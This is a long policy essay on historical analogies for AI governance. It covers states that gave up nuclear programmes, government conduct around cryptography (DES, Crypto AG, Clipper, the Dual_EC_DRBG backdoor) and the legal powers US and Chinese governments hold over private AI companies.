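President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), puts the number of countries able to build them at about 40, but only nine have them: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many of the others never wanted a bomb, so their restraint proves little, but some wanted one or once had one.

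| | What it had | What it gave up | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | Reactors and weapons research from the late 1940s | A programme that could probably have produced bombs in the 1960s | Cost, a divided governing party, likely American help in a war |
| **South Korea** | A secret programme from the early 1970s | A plutonium plant it had agreed to buy from France | American threats to reconsider the alliance |
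| **Taiwan** | A research reactor and secret plutonium work | The programme, finally in 1988 | American pressure, after a senior scientist defected |
| **South Africa** | Six finished bombs | All six, by 1991 | A fading military threat, isolation abroad, the coming change of government |
| **Ukraine** | About 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads, which Moscow controlled | All of them, by 1996 | Money, reactor fuel, recognition and security assurances |

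South Korea and Taiwan are the hardest cases to reconcile with the strong claim. Each faced a hostile neighbour that claimed its territory, had the engineers to build a bomb, and secretly worked on one. They stopped because the United States could take away something they needed more than a bomb. South Korea started its programme after the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops, and gave up the French plant when American officials made clear that the rest of the alliance was at stake.

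The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alone did not stop Taiwan, which ratified it in 1970 and carried on with its plutonium work. Taiwan halted the work under American pressure in the 1970s but later resumed some of it. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with evidence, and the Americans had the institute's reactor shut down.

Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons is harder to explain by alliance pressure because Sweden was neutral. Its military commanders wanted the weapons to use against a Soviet invasion, and in the 1950s Sweden seemed likely to build them. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and a bomb would have taken money from the air force. American planners intended to help Sweden in a war, but historians disagree about how much Swedish ministers relied on that help.

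South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear arsenal and then destroyed it. When President F. W. de Klerk ordered its destruction, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the Cold War was ending. Because the threat to South Africa was receding, its decision to disarm doesn't count against the strong claim. Critics of de Klerk also say that his government did not want to hand the bombs to its black successors.

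People often cite Ukraine as proof that a country should never give up nuclear weapons. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders in return for it giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Ukraine did so, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. It is less clear whether Ukraine could have kept a usable deterrent. It had the missiles but not the codes to launch them. Gaining control would have required time and money that a new and nearly bankrupt state did not have, and might have provoked Russia and lost Ukraine Western support.

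### Why some states build and others don't

Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) offers three explanations. In his security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it. In the domestic politics model, people who benefit from the programme, such as scientists, officers and politicians seeking popularity, drive the decision. In the norms model, a government acts on its idea of what a modern, respectable state does. France wanted the bomb partly because great powers had one. By the time Ukraine became independent, the NPT had made a new nuclear state look more like an outlaw.

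Sagan used India to illustrate the domestic model. Nuclear scientists had lobbied for a test for years, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved it when her government was facing strikes and protests. But almost any decision will fit at least one of the three models. For example, a French president who says only an independent bomb will keep France safe might be afraid, courting voters or thinking about national greatness.

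Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made a more exact prediction in *Nuclear Politics* (2017), which covers the histories of 16 countries. They argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. It has the opportunity if its own forces, or an ally's, are strong enough to deter its enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. They therefore expect that protected states won't want nuclear weapons and that weak, unprotected states won't be able to get them.

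This explains much of the record. South Korea became more interested in a bomb as American protection weakened. North Korea could pursue one because its artillery could hit Seoul and China backed it. Iran had neither advantage to the same degree, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, although it was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

France fits Debs and Monteiro's argument less well, because it had been an American ally in NATO for over a decade when it tested its first bomb in 1960. They can correctly answer that the French did not trust the United States to risk its own cities for theirs, but South Koreans had similar doubts and did not build a bomb. Unless researchers can measure an ally's reliability before they know whether the state built a bomb, they may call an alliance reliable only because the state did not build one.

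### What the treaty itself achieved

Many states that joined the NPT never wanted nuclear weapons, so members' restraint may reflect who joined more than any effect of the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's general willingness to make international commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and accounted for it when comparing members with non-members. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

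In a hypothetical example, 10% of non-members and 2% of members start a weapons programme, so the treaty seems to prevent four out of five programmes. The correction compares members only with non-members that are equally inclined to join treaties. If 4% of those non-members start a programme, the treaty prevents half of the programmes that its members would otherwise have started, which is still a large effect.

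The method can't remove the problem completely, because a country may support treaties in general and still want a bomb, as Sweden once did. Very few states have pursued nuclear weapons since 1970, so the estimate could change if researchers classified two or three of them differently. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of American pressure. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to end its weapons program.

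Even with these doubts, Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is some evidence that promises matter. A state that joins the treaty has to admit inspectors, gives other governments a rule to invoke and makes a later programme riskier to hide. These effects can constrain a state that has begun to waver. Because North Korea had signed the treaty, for example, it admitted the inspectors who caught its false declaration.

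### Great powers, from 1970 to 2026

None of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states has disarmed. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes relied on a stronger state for protection, no longer faced much of a threat, or could not use the weapons they had. A great power has no stronger state that could offer it protection in return for stopping, as the United States did for South Korea.

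Japan and Germany come closest to being exceptions. Both are rich, technically advanced and close to nuclear-armed rivals, and Japan owns enough separated plutonium for thousands of bombs. In 1993 Kenneth Waltz expected their reluctance to fade as memories of the Second World War did. More than thirty years later, neither has built a bomb. This counts against the version of realism that says every state with the means seeks the strongest weapon available. But both rely on American nuclear weapons for deterrence, and many realists would call them protected allies rather than great powers.

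Great powers have been more willing to limit their nuclear arsenals than to give them up. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that there were about 12,240 at the start of 2025, of which Russia had about 5,460 and the United States about 5,180. Most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when rivalry was weak.

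China is a more interesting case of restraint. For decades it kept no more than a few hundred warheads while the United States and Russia had many thousands. It could have afforded more, and a state that always sought as much power as possible would have built them. But the same institute's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 410 warheads in January 2023 to 600 in January 2025. If China is expanding its arsenal because it feels more threatened, its earlier restraint depended on the intensity of the rivalry, as the weak claim predicts.

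New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed inspections. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States had earlier withdrawn from the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after the Americans accused Russia of cheating. These treaties held for years, some for decades, but states abandoned them when their interests changed, mostly openly, by giving notice or letting a treaty expire.

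The NPT's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. Their previous two review conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had ended without an agreed final document. Countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear states recognised by the treaty have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament, and they have a point, since all five still have arsenals. A review conference cannot force a nuclear state to dismantle its weapons. The treaty has survived these disappointments because most of its members still prefer that their neighbours not have the bomb.

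### How far the comparison with AI goes

An idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan might work for AI. If an international body ran all the largest training projects, any national project on that scale would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to decide whether it was peaceful. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the plan's idea of international control because they think emerging technologies may need governance on a similar scale. Control of advanced chips could take the place of control of uranium, since few companies can make the chips.

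The timing is much worse for AI, however. In 1946 there was no civilian nuclear industry to shut down or hand over, while thousands of businesses already depend on the data centres that train and run AI. A ban on national uranium plants would have barely affected ordinary people, but a ban on large computing projects would affect products they use every day. Governments in 1946 had also seen two cities destroyed. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that governments may have to act on a future technology before they see any such demonstration.

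A nuclear state can also decide that it has enough warheads. Stafford and Trager, like Waltz, see little use in more of them once a country can retaliate after an attack. China's small arsenal was therefore sensible, and a ceiling of 1,550 warheads did little to reduce the security of the United States or Russia. They expect AI to be different, because each improvement is useful and nobody knows where the improvements stop. If so, two governments would struggle to find a level at which both could safely stop. However, a state that agreed to stop just short of transformative AI might still have something very valuable, whereas an almost-finished bomb is worth very little.

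Stafford and Trager also build a model based on the bargain in the NPT, in which a leader shares some technology and a laggard gives up the dangerous kind. Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would not work, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, so the leader has to keep its word. When AI is already valuable in the short run and the prize for coming first is large, a deal is possible in their model only if the laggard is close enough to force one, as China may be at about half a year behind.

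But the deal works only if the leader can share useful technology without giving away the dangerous part. Canada wrongly thought it had done that with India's reactor. Separating the two looks even harder with AI, since a model that helps a company write software may also help a rival build the next model.

The record on followers probably applies better to AI. A country such as South Korea or Britain might forgo its own superintelligence project if it could count on using an American one, and the United States would have the same kind of leverage it had over Seoul in the 1970s. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Under the same conditions, the United States and China could one day agree to keep transformative AI from everyone else. Both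 would intend to keep the technology, and the nuclear record gives much less reason to expect them to give it up.

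## Cryptography: public rules and secret capabilities

Encryption is a useful case of a powerful technology that governments struggle to keep from others, because it needs only mathematics and a computer, and anyone with a good method can copy it for free. Uranium is scarce, so governments can hope to keep track of it. AI falls somewhere between the two, because advanced chips are scarce but a trained model is a file that can be copied.

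Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Governments want it to protect their orders to armies and embassies, but they also want to read what other governments and criminals send. These aims conflict because everyone can use the same methods. A cipher that protects American banks also protects any foreign ministry that adopts it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), are each responsible for both protecting their government's messages and reading those of others.

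Cryptography provides better evidence than biological or nuclear weapons do of how far a government's secret conduct can differ from its public rules, but weaker evidence about broken promises, because governments have seldom promised not to break codes.

### A secret discovery in Britain

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key in secret, so armed forces had to deliver and guard huge numbers of keys. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he and his colleagues at GCHQ thought sharing a key in secret was unavoidable until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report suggested that a person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, although the two speakers had never shared a secret. Ellis realised that the recipient of a written message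 could also take part in encrypting it, and in 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them on an ordinary computer.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared secret in the open. Suppose they publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The first person secretly chooses 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The second secretly chooses 7, does the same and sends 17. The first then raises 17 to the 6th power and the second raises 8 to the 7th. Each divides the result by 23 and gets a remainder of 12, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper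 who saw only 5, 23, 8 and 17 could soon work out the secret, but with numbers of hundreds of digits this would take far too long.

GCHQ kept these methods, now called public-key cryptography, secret. As Ellis explains, cryptographers get the most value from their work by keeping it from possible opponents. But secrecy did not stop outsiders from making the same discovery. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method almost identical to Williamson's. The next year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a close variant of Cocks's. GCHQ had led by six years on the idea and less than four on Cocks's method, but made little use of either while computers were still slow. It did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

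### A strong cipher with a short key

In 1973, when U.S. banks and government offices were starting to keep sensitive records on computers, the National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose an encryption method for the government's unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help judge the entries. IBM's entry won and became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

The NSA made the cipher stronger in one way and weaker in another. It helped IBM improve the tables that scramble the data, but it also wanted a shorter key. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, the NSA asked for 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

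| Key length | Where it appeared | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software that American companies could easily export in the 1990s | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's design | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 425,000 years |

Many academics suspected that the NSA had also hidden a weakness in the tables. In April 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* cleared the NSA of tampering, but confirmed that it had convinced IBM a shorter key was enough. IBM would not explain some of its design choices because the NSA had asked it to keep them secret.

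Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new attack that worked well on many ciphers but poorly on DES. Coppersmith later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had designed DES to resist it from the start. To use it against DES, an attacker would need to get the user to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of text chosen by the attacker. The critics had been wrong about the tables, but they had good reason to worry about the key. One scientist had argued at a 1976 workshop that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day.

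DES looks like an attempt to satisfy both of the NSA's aims, protecting American communications and reading those of enemies. It protected Americans from most attackers, but not from one that could afford to build a special machine to break it, and in the 1970s few organisations apart from the NSA could. NSA officials had disagreed about whether to help with the standard, and some argued that protection mattered more in the long run.

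### Papers and patents

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that papers at an upcoming conference might break export law. The press took the letter as a threat from the agency, but Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff concluded that he had acted on his own. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the presentation went ahead.

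The government had a stronger power over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret. Inventors who disobey can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. An order lasts a year, but the office can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records one that the NSA imposed on a University of Wisconsin professor, George Davida, who had designed an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly in 1978, and the government lifted the order within months.

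Secrecy orders work poorly against ideas that have already spread. In 1987 the US Army obtained one on a method that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel for proving a person's identity. The inventors had already presented it to audiences in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days. The law also depends on inventors applying for a patent, and academics who want to give their work away have little reason to apply.

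The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a tougher law under which a new board could have restricted cryptographic information for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest. He then persuaded a group of academics to recommend that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing, and some did. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but a copy had already reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

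### Crypto AG

In the same years, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, were secretly selling weak encryption to other governments through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body (GPDel), American agencies had used the company since the 1950s with its Swedish owner's agreement. The CIA and the BND bought it together in 1970, and its customers eventually included more than 100 governments.

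Crypto AG sold strong machines to some customers and weak ones to others. The weak machines worked normally, but the agencies knew how to break their encryption with a realistic amount of effort. They read Egypt's messages during its 1978 peace talks with Israel and Argentina's during the 1982 Falklands War. Buyers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral.

The secret nearly got out several times. In 1977 the company's former head of research told Swiss police who owned it and that it was planting flaws in machines meant for export. Swiss army experts wanted to test one, but took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. The next year they concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the manual. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, as a spy and held him for nine months. After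 he came home, Swiss police questioned him and 20 others connected with the company. Two described tampering, but the police could not establish who owned the company.

Swiss foreign intelligence found out in the autumn of 1993. It told neither the police nor its own minister, and itself used what it had learned to read messages from the weak machines. Switzerland's defence minister first heard about it in 2019, a few months before journalists published the story.

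Other European governments joined in. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with added commentary, describes an alliance in which Denmark, Sweden, West Germany, the Netherlands and France shared details of the weakened ciphers. But a government that benefits from flaws in other people's equipment can't be sure that its own is free of them. According to the same source, a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak machines to Switzerland's own intelligence services and to the bank UBS.

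### Export controls and the Clipper chip

American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. In the early 1990s, a licence for ordinary software was easy to get only if the software's keys were no longer than 40 bits. Many companies therefore sold a weaker version abroad than at home. In 1995 a French researcher broke the encryption in the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

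Export controls failed against software that people gave away. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and within days people outside the United States had copies. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case without charges. His supporters published the program's code as a book, because the controls did not apply to printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and rebuilt the program. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption programs but refused to let him export the same programs on a disk.

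An export control that stops 99 of every 100 shipments mostly works for missiles but fails for software, because people can copy the one program that gets through as often as they like. Controls on encryption still affected people who never went looking for it, since for years they used whatever came with their browser. Current American export controls on AI concentrate on chips, which, unlike programs, cannot be downloaded.

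In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise for telephones, the Clipper chip. It encrypted calls with a strong 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed, but it also let the police in:

1. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the built-in key.
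3. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, unlock the block and listen.
4. The chip at the other end refused to work unless the block passed a check.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, and then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock. This took about 42 minutes on the device he tested, which was too long for an ordinary phone call but not for an email.

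Hardly anyone outside the government bought the Clipper chip. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose keys the American government held, and a careful criminal could use PGP instead. The administration had given up on Clipper by 1996, and its later plans to store keys with trusted third parties also failed.

By then, export controls were mainly hurting American companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. A panel of federal judges ruled the same year that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption code, because code was a form of speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. In January 2000 the government changed the rules to let companies export most consumer encryption, with keys of any length, after a review. This change is only weak evidence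 of restraint, because the government was giving up a control that no longer worked well.

### How a random-number standard could hide a back door

An encryption key is useless if an attacker can guess it, so computers make keys with a random-number generator. A typical generator keeps a secret number, called its state, which it uses to produce an output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict later outputs, and therefore the keys made from them, without breaking the cipher.

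In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the renamed Bureau of Standards, approved four random-number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses the geometry of elliptic curves, but the arithmetic of Williamson's method is enough to show the problem. Suppose a generator has two public constants, 5 and 10. To get an output, it raises 5 to the power of its state and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. It gets its next state the same way, using 10 instead of 5. Its designer chose 10 because 5 cubed leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23, but kept that reason secret.

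1. The state is 7, so the generator outputs 17.
2. Its next state, which it keeps secret, is 14.
3. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the secret number 3 raises 17 to the 3rd power. The remainder is 14, so she now has the next state.
4. She calculates that the next output will be 13, and can go on predicting outputs for as long as she likes.

This works for any state, because raising 5 to the power of the state and cubing the result gives the same remainder as raising 10 to the power of the state. In Dual_EC_DRBG the constants are two points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. If *P* is *d* times *Q*, anyone who knows *d* can do what the eavesdropper did. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Working out *d* from the two points is practically impossible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first. NIST published the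 NSA's points without showing how the agency had chosen them.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, without claiming that the NSA had done it on purpose. The generator was also slow, so most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a toolkit it sold to other software makers.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to weaken commercial encryption, on which the NSA spent about $250 million a year, and linked it to the standard. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the generator its default, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has *d*,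 but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

Another government may have exploited the same design against Americans. The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewall software. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with one of their own, which let them read traffic that customers thought was secure. Juniper discovered the tampering in 2015, and Bloomberg later linked the intruders to the Chinese government.

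### Britain's orders to Apple

Britain has sought access to encrypted data under a law that Parliament debated openly. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to hand over users' data. As Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains, the government keeps these notices secret and forbids companies from discussing them.

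Apple received one in January 2025. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes a tribunal document, based on assumed facts, which suggests that the order covered iCloud users worldwide, though officials would still have needed warrants for particular targets. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection service encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the service from Britain and said that it would never build a back door.

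Pressure from the US, an ally, narrowed the demand but did not end it. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The next month, according to City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups*, the Home Office issued a new notice limited to British users, and American officials stopped pressing.

Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026. The government would not confirm that the notice existed, although newspapers had quoted British officials about it. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the government had not shown that admitting the notice existed would harm national security, and confirmed that Apple had received one. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.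 They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, as Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out.

Meanwhile, the government has got some of what it wanted. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable in Britain. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, so it can hand over their contents when the law requires it.

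### Whether governments turned to secrecy after losing in public

Governments pursued access to encrypted information openly and secretly at the same time, so a public defeat closed only one route. Dual_EC_DRBG best fits a simpler pattern, in which governments lose a public argument about encryption and then seek access in secret, because the NSA put the generator forward within a few years of Clipper's failure. But the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in 1970, before there was any public argument to lose, and the British government insisted on secrecy even though it won its argument in Parliament.

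Only one of the secret programmes, the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG, clearly overlapped with a relevant international promise. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, agreed at the United Nations that states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology. The CIA owned the company until 2018. The promise was voluntary and vague, so American officials could deny breaking it, and it doesn't seem to have changed what the CIA did.

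### Rivals, criminals and intelligence agencies

Great-power rivalry explains only part of this. The Soviet Union and China did not buy Crypto AG's machines, though GPDel found that Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain some through third parties in 1988. The company was mostly useful for reading the messages of weaker states, and sometimes of allies. Similarly, some NSA officials in the late 1970s opposed any public fight over academic research because it might lead other countries, especially poorer ones, to buy better machines. Rivalry still mattered, because reading those countries' messages helped the United States compete with the Soviet Union.

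The CIA bought out the BND in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and kept the company for another 25 years. The Germans left because they feared the political damage of exposure after Bühler's arrest. Both governments had seen the same rival disappear, but only the CIA stayed, which suggests that it valued the intelligence for its own sake and that competition with the Soviet Union was not its main reason for owning the company.

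Clipper and the British notices were mainly about policing. The British government said it needed access to protect the public from terrorism, serious crime and child sexual abuse (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge*). It would presumably have wanted this access even if it had no foreign rivals. The purpose of Dual_EC_DRBG is harder to judge, because a back door in a widely used product would be useful against almost anyone.

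Rivalry can also make governments favour strong encryption. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and had probably reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Critics of Clipper had warned in the 1990s that foreign intelligence services could exploit access built for the police. That December, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

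### What publication, companies and courts prevented

Open publication ended the agencies' monopoly on public-key cryptography and exposed the flaws in Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG. But Dual_EC_DRBG remained an approved standard for more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, because their warning did not require anyone to act. Publication also did not help Crypto AG's customers, who could not inspect the company's designs properly.

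Companies responded differently. Apple refused to build a back door, while RSA took the NSA's money. The law matters, but so does what customers can see. Apple has made privacy part of its brand, whereas few of RSA's customers would have asked which random-number generator they were getting.

Courts have mostly made governments admit what they were doing. The American ruling on code as speech added to the pressure for looser export rules. The British tribunal has forced an admission but has not yet limited the Home Office's power. Neither court could have helped the governments that bought Crypto AG's machines, because those governments didn't know they had grounds for complaint.

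This history makes it harder to use monitoring devices built into chips to verify an AI agreement. A Chinese official who knew about Crypto AG would have good reason to suspect that an American-designed device did more than count computations. Publishing the design would help, but Dual_EC_DRBG had a published design, and its weakness lay in two unexplained constants. The two governments would need to choose such constants together, and each would need to take apart randomly chosen devices to check that they matched the design. Even these inspections might be inconclusive, since the Swiss army had a suspect machine to examine in 1982 and could not decide whether anyone had tampered with it.

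## How governments gain control of AI held by private companies

The British government can order Apple to change its product, but it relies on Apple to make the change. Governments depend on companies even more for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The United States owned the plants that made its first atomic bombs, but private companies own the leading AI models and employ the engineers who know how to build the next ones.

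When private companies hold transformative AI, a state that wants its power needs access to a company's AI, the ability to direct its use, or ownership of the company. If companies could reliably refuse, a great power might go without some uses of AI for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### From buying AI to owning it

| Means | What the government gains | Main limit in American law |
|---|---|---|
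| **Purchase** | Use of a model on agreed terms | The company can refuse to sell |
| **Security vetting** | A supplier it can trust with secret work | Works only on companies that want the work |
| **Licensing** | A veto over training or releasing a model | Congress has created no general licence for AI |
| **Export and access limits** | A say over who else can use a model | The government gets no use of the model itself |
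| **Compulsory orders** | Delivery ahead of other customers | May not reach changes to the product |
| **Nationalisation** | Full control of the company's property | Needs legal authority and fair compensation |

Governments usually start as customers of AI companies. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The department also cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

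A licensing requirement would give the government more power, because the government could stop a company from training or releasing a model by refusing it a licence. The United States has relied on voluntary arrangements instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions one such arrangement, a model-testing programme that the NSA runs under a June 2026 executive order.

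The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it doesn't entitle the government to use or direct any company's AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment alone gives Clayton no legal power over companies, so what he can demand of them depends on existing law.

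Export controls let the government decide who else may have a technology. American law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a rule on AI could restrict what a company shares with its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China. These powers are better suited to controlling transfers of model weights than access to a chatbot, because the department has generally treated using a program over the internet as a service rather than an export of the program.

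### What the Defense Production Act can force

The Defense Production Act comes closest to letting the US government demand AI from an unwilling company. Congress passed it in 1950 and has to renew it periodically. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also lets the government collect information from industry, and the Biden administration used this power to require reports on the largest AI training projects.

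The act is better suited to deciding who gets a product first than to changing the product. Its regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Suppose the government orders a model without the company's usual limits on use. If those limits exist only in the contract, the government is asking for the same product on different terms. But if the company has also trained the model to refuse certain tasks, it would have to make a new product to fill the order.

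Government lawyers could reply that a company shouldn't be able to escape the act by writing its objections into its standard terms. The company could answer that forcing it to retrain a model would violate its freedom of speech. No American court has decided whether the act allows the government to do this.

### Seizing or buying a company

Taking over an AI company would be harder still. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The original Defense Production Act had allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in the 1950s. Congress could pass a new law authorizing the takeover of AI companies, as it did for the railways before President Woodrow Wilson took control of them in 1917.

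The Constitution would still require the US government to pay fair compensation for a company it took over. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, about as much as the United States spends on its military in two years. The company's engineers could also resign the day after a takeover, because government ownership would not oblige them to stay.

A government can get some of the benefits of ownership more cheaply. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company might let officials block a sale to foreigners, but a veto would not let them order the company to do something.

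### China's powers

Chinese law gives the government broader powers, and companies have less chance of resisting them in court. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, a process that works much like licensing.

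The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Companies must provide party branches with what they need to operate, and state investors hold golden shares in some technology businesses. One such investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got a seat on its board. In 2020 the state also put recommendation algorithms like TikTok's under export control, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

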